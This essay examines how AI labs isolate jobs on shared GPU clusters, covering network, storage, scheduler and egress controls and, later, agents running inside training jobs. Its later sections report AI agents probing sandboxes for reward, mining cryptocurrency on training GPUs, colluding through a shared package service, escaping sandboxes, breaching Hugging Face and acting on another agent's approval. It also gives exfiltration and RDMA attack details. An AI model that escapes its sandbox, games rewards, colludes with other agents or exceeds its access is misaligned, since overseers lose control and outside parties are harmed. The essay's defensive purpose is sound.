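On machines such as Meta's GB200 systems, one NVLink network covers many nodes, so a job can have several whole nodes to itself and still share that network with another job. To keep the jobs apart, the operator has to give one tenant the entire group of nodes or configure the NVLink switches to divide it. An operator who divides the group must also test that division for leaks.

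Small experiments need to share nodes because giving each one a whole node would waste too much capacity. Suppose 64 researchers on the example cluster each need one GPU for debugging. Their sessions would fit on eight shared nodes, but giving each session its own node would take up 64 nodes, half the cluster, and leave 448 GPUs idle. Better scheduling can't avoid this waste without putting multiple jobs on the same node.

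The laboratory can limit the damage by sharing nodes only within a team. Two safety researchers who may read the same weights have little to steal from each other, so containers and time-slicing may be good enough. Jobs from different teams could each get a virtual machine and at least one whole GPU. MIG is a reasonable compromise for small jobs that handle no frontier weights.

Code sandboxes are a harder case. A reinforcement-learning job that gives a model 500 programming problems and eight attempts at each has to run 4,000 programs that no person has read, too many to give each its own machine. Ordinary containers would add little overhead, but all the programs on a node would share one kernel. Firecracker would give each program its own microVM and kernel. The microVMs themselves would add at most 20 gigabytes of memory for all 4,000 programs, which is little when spread over several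 servers, though the kernels and the programs' data would need additional memory.

The laboratory also has to decide where the sandboxes run. GPU nodes often have spare processor cores, and using them costs almost nothing. But the same nodes hold the model's weights, so a program that escaped its sandbox could expose them. Most sandboxes only test code and don't need a GPU, so the laboratory can put them on separate servers that hold no weights or valuable credentials. A program that escaped there would still have to cross the network to reach the weights.

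## Keeping jobs apart across the network, storage and shared services

A job with 96 nodes to itself still shares the network, the storage and the control plane with every other job on the cluster. If a program escapes a sandbox on a separate server, the network settings and the services it can contact determine whether it can reach the weights.

### Why the back-end network is hard to police

Because RDMA bypasses the operating system, programs on different nodes arrange access to each other's memory in advance:

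1. A program registers a region of memory with its network card, and the card issues a remote key for that region.
2. The program sends the key and the region's address to a partner program on another node.
3. The partner's card sends a read or write request that contains both.
4. The first card checks the key and carries out the request.

According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, the network card checks the remote key in hardware, and even an attacker with administrator rights on the node can't turn the check off. NVIDIA makes much of the hardware for InfiniBand, a type of network built for RDMA. But a remote key works like a password. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a leaked key, or one that covers too much memory, can let one tenant read or corrupt another's data. The operating system doesn't see individual transfers, so it can't log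 them. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists the inability to audit these accesses among the problems of RDMA storage.

Inspecting the traffic in software would be too slow. Suppose each card on the example cluster sends 400 gigabits a second in packets of 4,096 bytes. That is

400 × 10⁹ / (4,096 × 8) ≈ 12.2 million packets a second

or one every 82 nanoseconds. If a check took a processor core one microsecond per packet, each card would need about 12 cores, and a node with eight cards would need 98. The checks therefore have to happen in the cards and switches, and they have to be simple.

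Early cards did some of these checks badly. A remote key has 32 bits, so guessing a random one would take about two billion attempts on average. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found that three popular generations of cards from Mellanox, now part of NVIDIA, issued keys in a predictable sequence. In *ReDMArk* (2021), Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues used weaknesses like this to inject packets by impersonating another node, access memory without permission and stop other programs from communicating. With their code, Taranov and Rothenberger published a list of ten weaknesses, including predictable connection numbers and the lack of encryption.

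*NeVerMore* (2022) then showed that a user without administrator rights could inject packets into the RDMA connections of other programs on the same machine. The attack worked even on connections protected with IPsec, a standard way to encrypt network traffic, because the attacker's packets came from the same machine as the real ones.

Researchers have since proposed several fixes. Xing, Hsu and colleagues built Bedrock, which uses programmable switches to check where packets come from, control access and keep logs. It needs no changes to the network cards or the operating system, and they report that transfers run at full speed. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes another design, sRDMA, which adds authentication and encryption to the protocol itself. But *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) still describes RDMA as lacking built-in encryption. It is unclear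 how many of the ten weaknesses remain in current cards and drivers, so an operator should assume that two hostile tenants on the same RDMA network can attack each other unless something else keeps them apart.

### Dividing the network between tenants

The operator divides an InfiniBand network into partitions, and a central program called the subnet manager assigns each network card to one or more of them. Ordinary packets carry a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, which allows 32,768 values, and the remaining bit marks the card as a full or limited member. Two cards can communicate if they are in the same partition and at least one is a full member. Every card also belongs to a default partition so that it can reach the subnet manager. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* tells operators to make ordinary nodes limited members of the default partition, since full members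 could use it to contact each other.

The cloud provider Oracle has described how it made this safe for customers with administrator rights on whole machines. Both the card's firmware and the switch next to it check the partition key, so tampering with the card alone doesn't bypass the check. However, Oracle found a weakness. The subnet manager recognises cards by a 64-bit hardware identifier, which an administrator on the node can change. If an attacker copies the identifier of another customer's card, the subnet manager may disable both cards.

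Oracle uses a file that lists which card belongs at which switch port. If the wrong identifier appears at a port, the subnet manager closes only that port. Oracle also gives every device a different management key, replaces the keys daily, and sets the cards to block management packets from customers' machines. The design is convincing, but Oracle is describing its own product and reports no attack on it by outsiders.

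NVIDIA's marketing describes InfiniBand's security less carefully than its manuals do. One post says fixed hardware identifiers make spoofing "nearly impossible", but NVIDIA's security guide warns that an untrusted card can report a false identity. Another post calls tenants "cryptographically" separated, but the guide says InfiniBand's keys are not used for cryptography. The second post also says that operators underuse these security features. NVIDIA now sells preset profiles that turn them on together, and it would help a customer to ask which profile its provider uses.

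On Ethernet, operators can give each tenant a virtual network. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* describes a version in which the switches keep a separate routing table for each tenant. When a packet arrives from a port that belongs to tenant A, the switch looks up its destination only in A's table, which has no route to tenant B. The operator configures these tables on the switches, so a compromised node can't move itself into another tenant's network.

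That protection weakens when tenants share a node. In Juniper's example, a server has eight GPUs and eight network cards, and the cards belong to different tenants' networks. If a job uses the wrong card, its traffic enters another tenant's network. Environment variables can set which card a job uses, but a malicious job can change them. Juniper suggests this method for laboratories and early testing, and something stricter, such as Kubernetes, for production.

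Operators can also enforce the rules on a DPU (data processing unit), a network card with its own processors and operating system. The DPU can filter a node's traffic even after an attacker has taken over the node, provided the node can't reconfigure the card. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the default mode of NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs lets the node's administrator switch the DPU to a plain network card and reset it. On a BlueField-3, this turns off the processors that run the filter. A "zero trust" mode prevents the change from the node's side, but operators have to turn it on.

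| Mechanism | Who configures it | Can a compromised node undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partitions | The operator, through the subnet manager | Not with switch checks, protected management keys and a fixed list of cards and ports |
| Virtual networks on Ethernet | The operator, on the switches | No, but jobs on a shared node may be able to use another tenant's card |
| DPU in its default mode | The operator, on the card or from the node | Yes, unless the operator has locked the setting |
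| DPU in zero-trust mode | The operator, on the card or through its management controller | Not through the normal controls |
| Private sections on Isambard-AI | The control plane, through a privileged program on the node | Probably, at the node's own card |

These mechanisms all control which machines can communicate, but none inspects what the machines send. A reinforcement-learning job needs its training nodes, text generators and sandboxes to exchange data. The ordinary front-end network is enough for the sandboxes, because they exchange small programs and test results. If they shared a partition with the training nodes and text generators, a program that escaped from a sandbox would be on the same RDMA network as the weights.

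### When large jobs compete for the network

A partition doesn't reserve bandwidth, so two jobs that can't communicate may still slow each other down. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the network. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) reports a stress test in which three jobs, each using thousands of GPUs, exchanged data constantly. The worst-affected job lost at most 5 percent of its bandwidth. *MonkeyTree* (2026) evaluated a 1,024-GPU cluster whose racks could send out only a quarter of the traffic their nodes could produce. Jobs ran 26 percent slower on average, even with Crux, a system that schedules communication to reduce congestion.

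A loss of bandwidth affects only the part of a training step that waits for the network. Suppose a step spends 70 percent of its time calculating and 30 percent exchanging data, without any overlap. If congestion leaves a fraction *b* of the normal bandwidth, the step takes

0.7 + 0.3 / *b*

times as long as before. With *b* = 0.95, the slowdown is 1.6 percent. With *b* = 0.5, it is 30 percent, which would add nine days to the 30-day run on the example cluster. An operator can buy more switch capacity or keep each job on fewer switches. *MonkeyTree* proposes moving running jobs so that fewer of them share the links out of a rack. This is more practical for training than for ordinary cloud programs, because training jobs usually fill whole servers and there are fewer pieces to move.

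Jobs that share a network card can interfere much more. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an attack on a card with a 100-gigabit link. One tenant was sending data at 91.5 gigabits a second when another opened 100 connections and sent tiny messages over them. The first tenant's rate fell to 3.3 gigabits a second, although total traffic on the link was only about 38. The card keeps details of its connections in about two megabytes of fast memory, and the details of the attacker's connections had pushed out those of the victim's.

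Splitting a network card into virtual cards doesn't stop one tenant from cutting another's bandwidth. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) gave the attacker and victim separate virtual cards on a BlueField-3, and the victim still lost about 94 percent of its bandwidth. MTRDMA limits how many connections each tenant can open, which cut the loss in a similar test from 94.5 to 0.08 percent. Its developers say it contains resource use but don't claim it is a security boundary, because part of the check runs inside the tenant's own program. Large training jobs avoid this attack by taking whole nodes, so it mainly affects small experiments that share nodes.

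### Checkpoints, datasets and caches

Many jobs need to read the same files, so storage can't be as strictly separate as memory. A parallel file system usually checks permission to read a file using the user number that the node sends with the request. In many common configurations, the storage servers accept that number without verifying it. An attacker who becomes administrator on one node can claim to be any researcher and read whatever that researcher can. A setting called root squash denies special rights to the administrator account, but it doesn't stop an attacker who first switches to an ordinary user's number.

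The storage servers can require cryptographic proof of each user's identity. They can also limit what each node can access, for example by restricting the evaluation team's nodes to the evaluation directory and the checkpoints under test. When the scheduler gives a node to another team, the control plane has to change these limits before the next job starts.

Encryption helps if different jobs have different keys. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues used encrypted volumes on the nodes' own drives for sensitive data, which limited storage to what those nodes could hold. One key per team would be a poor choice for a laboratory. All four teams on the example cluster read the pretraining team's checkpoints, so they would all need its key, which would also open everything else that team had encrypted with it. With one key per checkpoint, a key service could give the evaluation job only the key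 for last night's checkpoint. Encryption would then protect the other checkpoints even if someone attached the wrong directory or stole a disk. It wouldn't protect the checkpoint the job had opened, because the node would hold both the key and the decrypted weights.

Separate keys also increase the storage needed for shared data. If each of the four teams encrypted its own copy of a 100-terabyte dataset, the cluster would have to store 400 terabytes. A laboratory can reasonably keep ordinary training data in one shared, read-only copy and divide access more finely only for weights.

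It also makes sense to keep weights and experiment data on separate storage systems, with different administrators and credentials. Researchers constantly create, copy and share logs, plots and test results. If the weights are on the same system, a mistake in the permissions for those files can expose a checkpoint. If most experiments never connect to the weight store, a malicious package in one of them cannot steal a checkpoint.

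Shared files can also carry attacks between jobs. Many machine-learning programs have stored checkpoints in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when another program opens the file. A contractor who can write to a shared folder could leave a malicious checkpoint there for someone with more access to load. Formats that hold only numbers prevent this, and recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, by default restrict what a checkpoint can run. Similarly, if every job can write to a cache of prepared data or compiled programs, one job can change what all the others use, so a separate service should fill the cache and give jobs read-only access.

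### How Slurm knows who sent a request

Slurm has traditionally used a program called MUNGE to identify users. Every node holds a copy of the same secret key. When a researcher submits a job, MUNGE on her node creates a credential containing her user ID and the time, and protects it with the key. Slurm's controller checks the credential with its own copy of the key. By default, the credential expires after five minutes.

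An ordinary user can't read the key, but an administrator on any node can. An attacker who takes over one node can therefore create valid credentials for any user, submit jobs as a pretraining researcher and cancel other teams' jobs. The credentials expire quickly, but the attacker can keep making new ones until the operator replaces the key on every node. Slurm now has its own authentication method, but it also normally relies on a key shared across the cluster.

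In a standard Kubernetes cluster, each node has its own credential, and a common setting limits it to information about the pods on that node, which reduces what an attacker gains by stealing it. An operator who uses Slurm must make it very hard for jobs to gain administrator rights. If tenants have those rights by design, as on bare metal, each tenant needs a separate controller and key.

### What happened to exposed Ray clusters

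Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a Python program over many machines. Laboratories use it for reinforcement learning and other work. For years, anyone who could reach Ray's job interface could submit code without a password. Security researchers reported this as a flaw in 2023. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, replied that it had designed Ray this way because users were supposed to run it only inside a trusted network.

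Many users had exposed their Ray clusters to the internet. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into such clusters for about seven months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and gained access to database passwords and to tokens for cloud and AI services. Because Anyscale disputed that there was a flaw, some security scanners did not warn about it.

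In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's scheduling functions to spread mining software from machine to machine. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of its first report. The count doesn't show how many of these servers the attackers had taken over. Ray has since added optional token authentication.

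A firewall around the cluster would have stopped attacks from the internet, but it doesn't protect jobs inside the cluster from each other. If a sandbox can reach the evaluation team's Ray interface, a program that escapes the sandbox can submit code that runs with the evaluation job's access to weights. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues gave each Ray cluster its own private section of the back-end network. An admission rule automatically adds the request for a private section, so users can't forget it. Operators should also restrict access to Ray's job interface on the front-end network and turn on authentication.

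### Indirect routes through shared services

Most jobs also need a few services that are easy to overlook. A package mirror supplies software, a name resolver turns machine names into network addresses, and a logging service collects messages and measurements. A job can reach whatever its reachable services can reach. If *D*(*j*) is the set of machines and services that job *j* can contact directly, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are its members, then

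reach(*j*) = *D*(*j*) ∪ reach(*s*₁) ∪ reach(*s*₂) ∪ …

This is the worst case, because a service may pass on only a few kinds of request. An administrator should still start from the worst case and remove a route only after checking what the service in between will do.

The evaluation job that reads weights on the example cluster has no internet access. But if its package mirror downloads missing packages on demand, the job can make the mirror fetch a package from an outside server. An attacker who controls that server can also read data hidden in the names of the requested packages. This is another case of the confused deputy, because the job has a legitimate reason to use the mirror, which has a legitimate reason to use the internet.

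Name resolution can leak data in a similar way. If a job looks up a name under a domain that an attacker owns, the resolver normally forwards the query to the attacker's server. A job that looks up 100 names a second, each carrying 100 bytes of hidden data, would leak data about as fast as the covert channel over NVLink, so this is more of a threat to passwords than to model weights.

Logs can contain passwords or training examples, and some laboratories send them to an outside company that draws charts of training runs. A job that can write to these logs can use them to send out any data it can read. The logging software may also have flaws. In 2021, attackers could take over many servers just by getting Log4j, a widely used logging program, to record a specially written line of text.

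The laboratory could run a separate set of these services for jobs that handle weights. In that set, the mirror would hold only approved packages, the resolver would answer only for internal names, and the log collector would have no outside connection. The separation would also prevent an attacker from using a job without weights to take over a service that jobs with weights depend on. Researchers would lose some convenience, mostly when they need a new package.

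### Limits on outgoing traffic

Some connection to the outside usually remains, so a laboratory can also limit how much data leaves. If an attacker can use the whole limit, stealing a file of *S* bytes takes

time = 8 × *S* / (*c* × *r*)

where *r* is the limit in bits a second and *c* is how many times smaller the attacker can make the file.

| Outgoing rate | Compression | Time to copy 1 terabyte of weights |
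|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | None | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | None | 9.3 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 4 times smaller | 2.3 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 10 times smaller | 22 hours |
| 1% of 10 megabits a second | None | 2.5 years |
| 1% of 10 megabits a second | 10 times smaller | 93 days |

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its model weights. It expected to lower the limits over time, until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic did not disclose the limits, so outsiders can't place it in the table.

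The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has hardware enforce the limit. They acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, which is often realistic for a training cluster. Ten megabits a second allows 108 gigabytes a day, enough for many logs and test scores. The main exception is the finished model, which has to leave when the laboratory deploys it. That transfer needs a separate, faster route with its own approvals, and a thief would try to use that route.

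Compression weakens the limit on outgoing data, especially because a thief can accept drawbacks that a normal user wouldn't. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that attackers could compress weights further than developers normally do, and considers ways to make weights harder to compress. Defenders can also use compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do. A laboratory that compressed its legitimate outgoing text could set a lower limit without blocking anyone's work.

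A patient thief can also stay far below the limit, for example by hiding pieces of the weights in a model's answers or other ordinary output and collecting them over months. An alarm for unusual traffic could easily miss this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have produced the answers leaving a server. It also recommends letting a message leave only if it answers an incoming request. These checks suit inference better than research, where a job's output can be almost anything.

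The limit also has to cover all exits together. If 20 services on the example cluster could each send 10 megabits a second, a thief using all of them could copy the terabyte in about 11 hours. A daily or monthly total for the whole cluster would be a useful second limit, because slow leaks count toward it too. At 10 gigabytes a month, a thief would need ten months to copy the weights, even compressed to a tenth of their size.

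## Jobs in which an AI model acts

A limit on outgoing traffic works the same way whatever program is running, but other controls depend on somebody knowing what a job will do. This is harder to predict when the job contains an AI agent, a model that chooses its own actions and carries them out with software tools. During a reinforcement-learning run or an evaluation, an agent might write a program, install a package, run the program, and try something else if the program fails.

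### How agents differ from ordinary programs

Reviewed code determines most of what an ordinary job does, but in an agent's job it mainly passes text between the model and its tools, and the model writes commands while the job runs. Two runs of the same signed container can therefore do completely different things. A reviewer can decide which tools the agent gets and what those tools can reach, but can't approve the model's commands in advance.

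Many copies of an agent usually run at once. A reinforcement-learning job that makes 4,000 attempts at its tasks runs 4,000 copies of the same model. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in its sandbox, independently of the others. The chance that at least one finds a gap is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

On average, four of the 4,000 copies would find a way out. The other 3,996 would stay inside if the copies couldn't communicate, but if they can all write to the same folder, one of the four can leave instructions there for the rest. The laboratory therefore needs to keep the copies apart, even though they belong to one job and one team.

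Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to look for gaps. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability *h*, and an attempt to find the answer by probing the environment succeeds with probability *q*. If the model probes in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its average reward is

reward = (1 − *p*) × *h* + *p* × *q*

When probing succeeds more often than honest attempts, a model earns more reward by probing more, so training makes probing more common unless the grader penalises it. If a task is broken and honest attempts can't succeed, even occasional success from probing is enough for training to reinforce it.

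OpenAI found examples of agents probing for gaps when it reviewed its training runs in the summer of 2026. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it into its answer and got a reward. Similar probing became more common during one training run, and was especially frequent when tools or internet access that the agent expected didn't work. The logs are good evidence that training sometimes rewarded probing, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused the whole increase, since a model that is getting better at everything will also get better at finding gaps.

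### GPUs diverted from a training run

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, reports that an agent called ROME used some of its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine, although none of its tasks called for either. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a wrong network setting, but then compared the times of the alerts with its training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

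The matching times and logged commands support this account. But the account is short and omits the number of GPUs and the hours lost, so outsiders can't easily rule out other explanations, such as a malicious package that the agent had installed.

A scheduler would probably fail to detect this kind of theft because the GPUs already belong to the job. If an agent on the example cluster took 8 of the reinforcement-learning team's 256 GPUs for a week, the control plane would charge the team for 1,344 GPU-hours as usual, and the GPUs would look busy. Running the sandboxes on servers without GPUs would prevent it more reliably than monitoring utilisation.

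### Whose permissions an agent should hold

When the evaluation researcher starts an agent to repair her test program, there has to be a rule for whose permissions the control plane checks. The simplest rule is to let the agent act as her. That requires no new account, the agent can't do anything she couldn't do herself, and a person remains responsible. This works well enough for an assistant that suggests a command and waits for her to approve it.

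A researcher's own account is a poor choice for an AI agent that works alone for hours. The agent gets all of her access, so if she can read 40 checkpoints, it can too, even though it may need only one. The logs show her name whether she or the agent opened a file, and an administrator can't cut off the agent without cutting her off too.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a case in which an agent noticed that a machine it had been using was gone. The agent then connected, without a good reason, to other machines that belonged to its owner, and also tried to connect to colleagues' machines. The access rules blocked the attempts on colleagues' machines but did not restrict the agent's access to the rest of its owner's work. OpenAI's new monitoring also missed the behaviour, which the company rated as low in severity.

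A separate identity gives the agent its own name in the logs and its own, shorter list of permissions:

agent's permissions = permissions of the person who started it ∩ permissions the task needs

The symbol ∩ means the agent gets only what is in both sets. The first set prevents a contractor from using an agent as a confused deputy to read weights he isn't allowed to see. The second set excludes the other 39 checkpoints. If the agent starts another agent or submits a job, that new agent or job should get no more than its parent's permissions and should count toward the same GPU limit. Otherwise an agent could get around its limits by starting a job that doesn't have them.

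A separate identity is clearly better for agents that run unattended, but it takes work. Someone has to list what each type of task needs, and the control plane has to issue and cancel thousands of credentials automatically. If the list is too short, the task is broken, and OpenAI's agents were most likely to probe when a task was broken. The agent therefore needs a permitted way to report a missing file and stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is making more use of graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

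A laboratory must also decide whose approval an agent may accept. In the July incident, one agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to run code on another company's systems. A second agent posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is training its models to distrust such instructions. That may help, but a request to go beyond a task should still go through the control plane, which can verify that the approval came from someone authorised to give it.

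### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access. But many research workloads used the same credential to log in to one internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately could all write to the service, so they used it to exchange messages.

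OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message in the package service | Nothing yet |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the service | One team noticed, but the leaders of the July response were unaware of the message board |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
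| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials and began to rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Had just resumed the hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | Did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert, linked its agents to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluations |
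| 25 July | – | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents escaped their sandboxes, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently with Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

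The agents were mostly looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

Sharing made the incident much worse because an agent in one run could use what an agent in another had discovered. Between 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Separate credentials would have made it easier to identify and cut off the responsible run, but they would not have isolated the runs as long as each could still leave something in the service for the others to find.

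The response also failed. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The staff on call correctly traced it to an evaluation that was using the package service as a message board, but they apparently treated it as a contained experiment. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

Stopping a small job costs very little in comparison with a breach. Suppose an evaluation on two nodes of the example cluster sets off a similar alert. Pausing it for a day would cost 16 × 24 = 384 GPU-hours. If a breach would force the laboratory to pause all 1,024 GPUs for two weeks, that would cost 344,064 GPU-hours. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a breach is greater than

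384 / 344,064 ≈ 0.11 percent

The same calculation gives 5.4 percent for the 768-GPU pretraining run. Both figures are too high if a breach would also harm other companies, as this one did. Stopping one run in June might not have been enough at OpenAI, because agents in other runs were also using the message board. But it would have been a cheap precaution while staff found out how far the problem had spread.

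### Rules based on the risk of each job

OpenAI's August rules depend largely on a workload's risk, so a laboratory that follows this approach has to decide what makes a job risky. The task alone is a poor guide to risk. On 8 May, four days before the first message in the package service, an agent doing a spreadsheet exercise tried to break into the service to reach links in the exercise that it couldn't open.

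A safer rule uses the most dangerous part of the job:

risk(job) = the highest of risk(model), risk(tools) and risk(task)

A spreadsheet exercise would then get a high rating if the model doing it is a skilled hacker. On the example cluster, the rule might lead to three tiers:

| Tier | Example | What the job can reach | After a serious alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reviewed code that inspects a checkpoint, with no agent | The checkpoint | A person investigates while the job runs |
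| Medium | An agent with modest hacking skills takes a programming test | Its own sandbox and a read-only set of packages | Staff pause it unless they can quickly show that the alert is false |
| High | Any agent that might be able to break out of its sandbox | Its own sandbox, on a server that holds no weights | The control plane stops it, and a named person must approve a restart |

OpenAI also requires two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of getting through each layer. If the layers fail independently, it has a 0.25 percent chance of getting through both. But suppose one administrator account can change both layers, and the agent has a 1 percent chance of taking over that account. The total is then

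0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 1.25 percent

and most of the risk comes from the shared account. This is a realistic concern, because on 19 July OpenAI's agents reached a store of internal secrets that included credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI says its new controls are designed to prevent a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundary.

Monitoring is the other main part of the new rules. In the system OpenAI describes, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The rules require this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the July attack. For Astra, they require it whenever the model uses tools.

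If 160 of the reinforcement-learning team's 256 GPUs on the example cluster generate text, monitoring would take about 32 more GPUs, at OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20 percent. That is half of the safety team's share, so the laboratory would need to decide whose quota they come from.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this one. A more realistic test of the system came in September.

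### Stopping a job that is already running

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Its search tool didn't help, so it exploited a misconfigured name resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, OpenAI's monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon after. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the same times.

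The time that an agent has outside its boundary is

exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

In September, detection took at most 15 of the roughly 165 minutes in total, so detecting the problem twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes. If this was a top-priority alert, the staff far exceeded the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's August rules. Detection had improved greatly since the spring, but the company still couldn't reliably act on what it detected.

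An agent's job is harder to stop than an ordinary one because its parts often run on different machines. Killing the training program may not stop the sandboxes, the text generators or other jobs the agent has submitted. A sensible procedure would first block the sandboxes' network connections and cancel the job's credentials. It would then stop updates to the weights, save the logs and end the remaining processes. A preempted job benefits from a few minutes' warning, but an escaped agent could use those minutes to do more damage. The training program can still save a checkpoint after the agent has lost its connections.

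Stopping the updates quickly matters because a model in reinforcement learning can learn from the breach. If the chatbot's answer had been correct, the grader might have rewarded the agent for getting it. The agents that started the second message board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident.

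The command that stops a job also has to come from outside the job, using credentials the job can't reach. A laboratory should regularly test the command on harmless runs, since an untested automatic stop may fail when needed. After the July incident, OpenAI began building tools that let responders halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. It wants severe alerts to eventually stop a run without waiting for a person.

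An agent or employee who can trigger false alerts could use automatic stops to interrupt other people's work. The laboratory should therefore have each alert stop only the job that caused it, unless there is evidence that the problem has spread.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the September incident. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October and published its new policy in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. Its frontier models now train without access to the live internet, and most evaluations also run without it.

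Many of these models are meant to browse the web for users, so they still need web pages to train on. OpenAI built what it calls an offline world, a large collection of stored and indexed web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and programming environments inside it, and can communicate only with authorised agents. If an agent tries to cheat by attacking a website, it can damage only a copy.

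Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the cluster still has some outside connections, which OpenAI kept for measurements, logs and authentication. OpenAI then used a large amount of computing to have its own agents attack the system and look for weaknesses. The agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited internet access. They also found ways to escape from virtual machines and to communicate between machines that should have been separate.

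The test favoured the attackers because OpenAI gave them code and configuration details that an agent in training would normally have to discover for itself. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the attackers found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. If that is right, an agent that escapes will probably set off an alert. Protection then depends on stopping the run in time, which did not happen in September.

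The offline world is meant to keep agents in different runs from exchanging messages, but they could still do so if they can write to the same simulated website. The stored pages should be read-only, and each run should get its own copy of any simulated application that accepts posts or files. The laboratory can delete those copies when the run ends.

Anthropic has made similar changes. Its August limits on standing access and checks between internal services would make a stolen or shared credential less useful to an agent. About two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* connects both companies' restrictions to incidents in which models reached outside systems. Denying access by default also directly addresses the setup mistake behind three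 of Anthropic's incidents.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged these restrictions in three stages, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes to contain the model. When employees start to use the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the company adds protections against misuse by customers.

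This sequence makes sense because a half-trained model may behave worse than the finished one and has fewer safeguards. But models at different stages run side by side on a shared cluster. An employee's coding assistant might be at the second stage and have permission to change the code of a sandbox that holds a first-stage model. The laboratory would have to protect that code from the assistant as carefully as from the model inside it.

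### Whether disconnection costs too much

After the incidents, many people asked why AI companies didn't unplug their models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the security benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

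An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments in which models learn. Each new environment may need another connection. But the engineer thought the problem was solvable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

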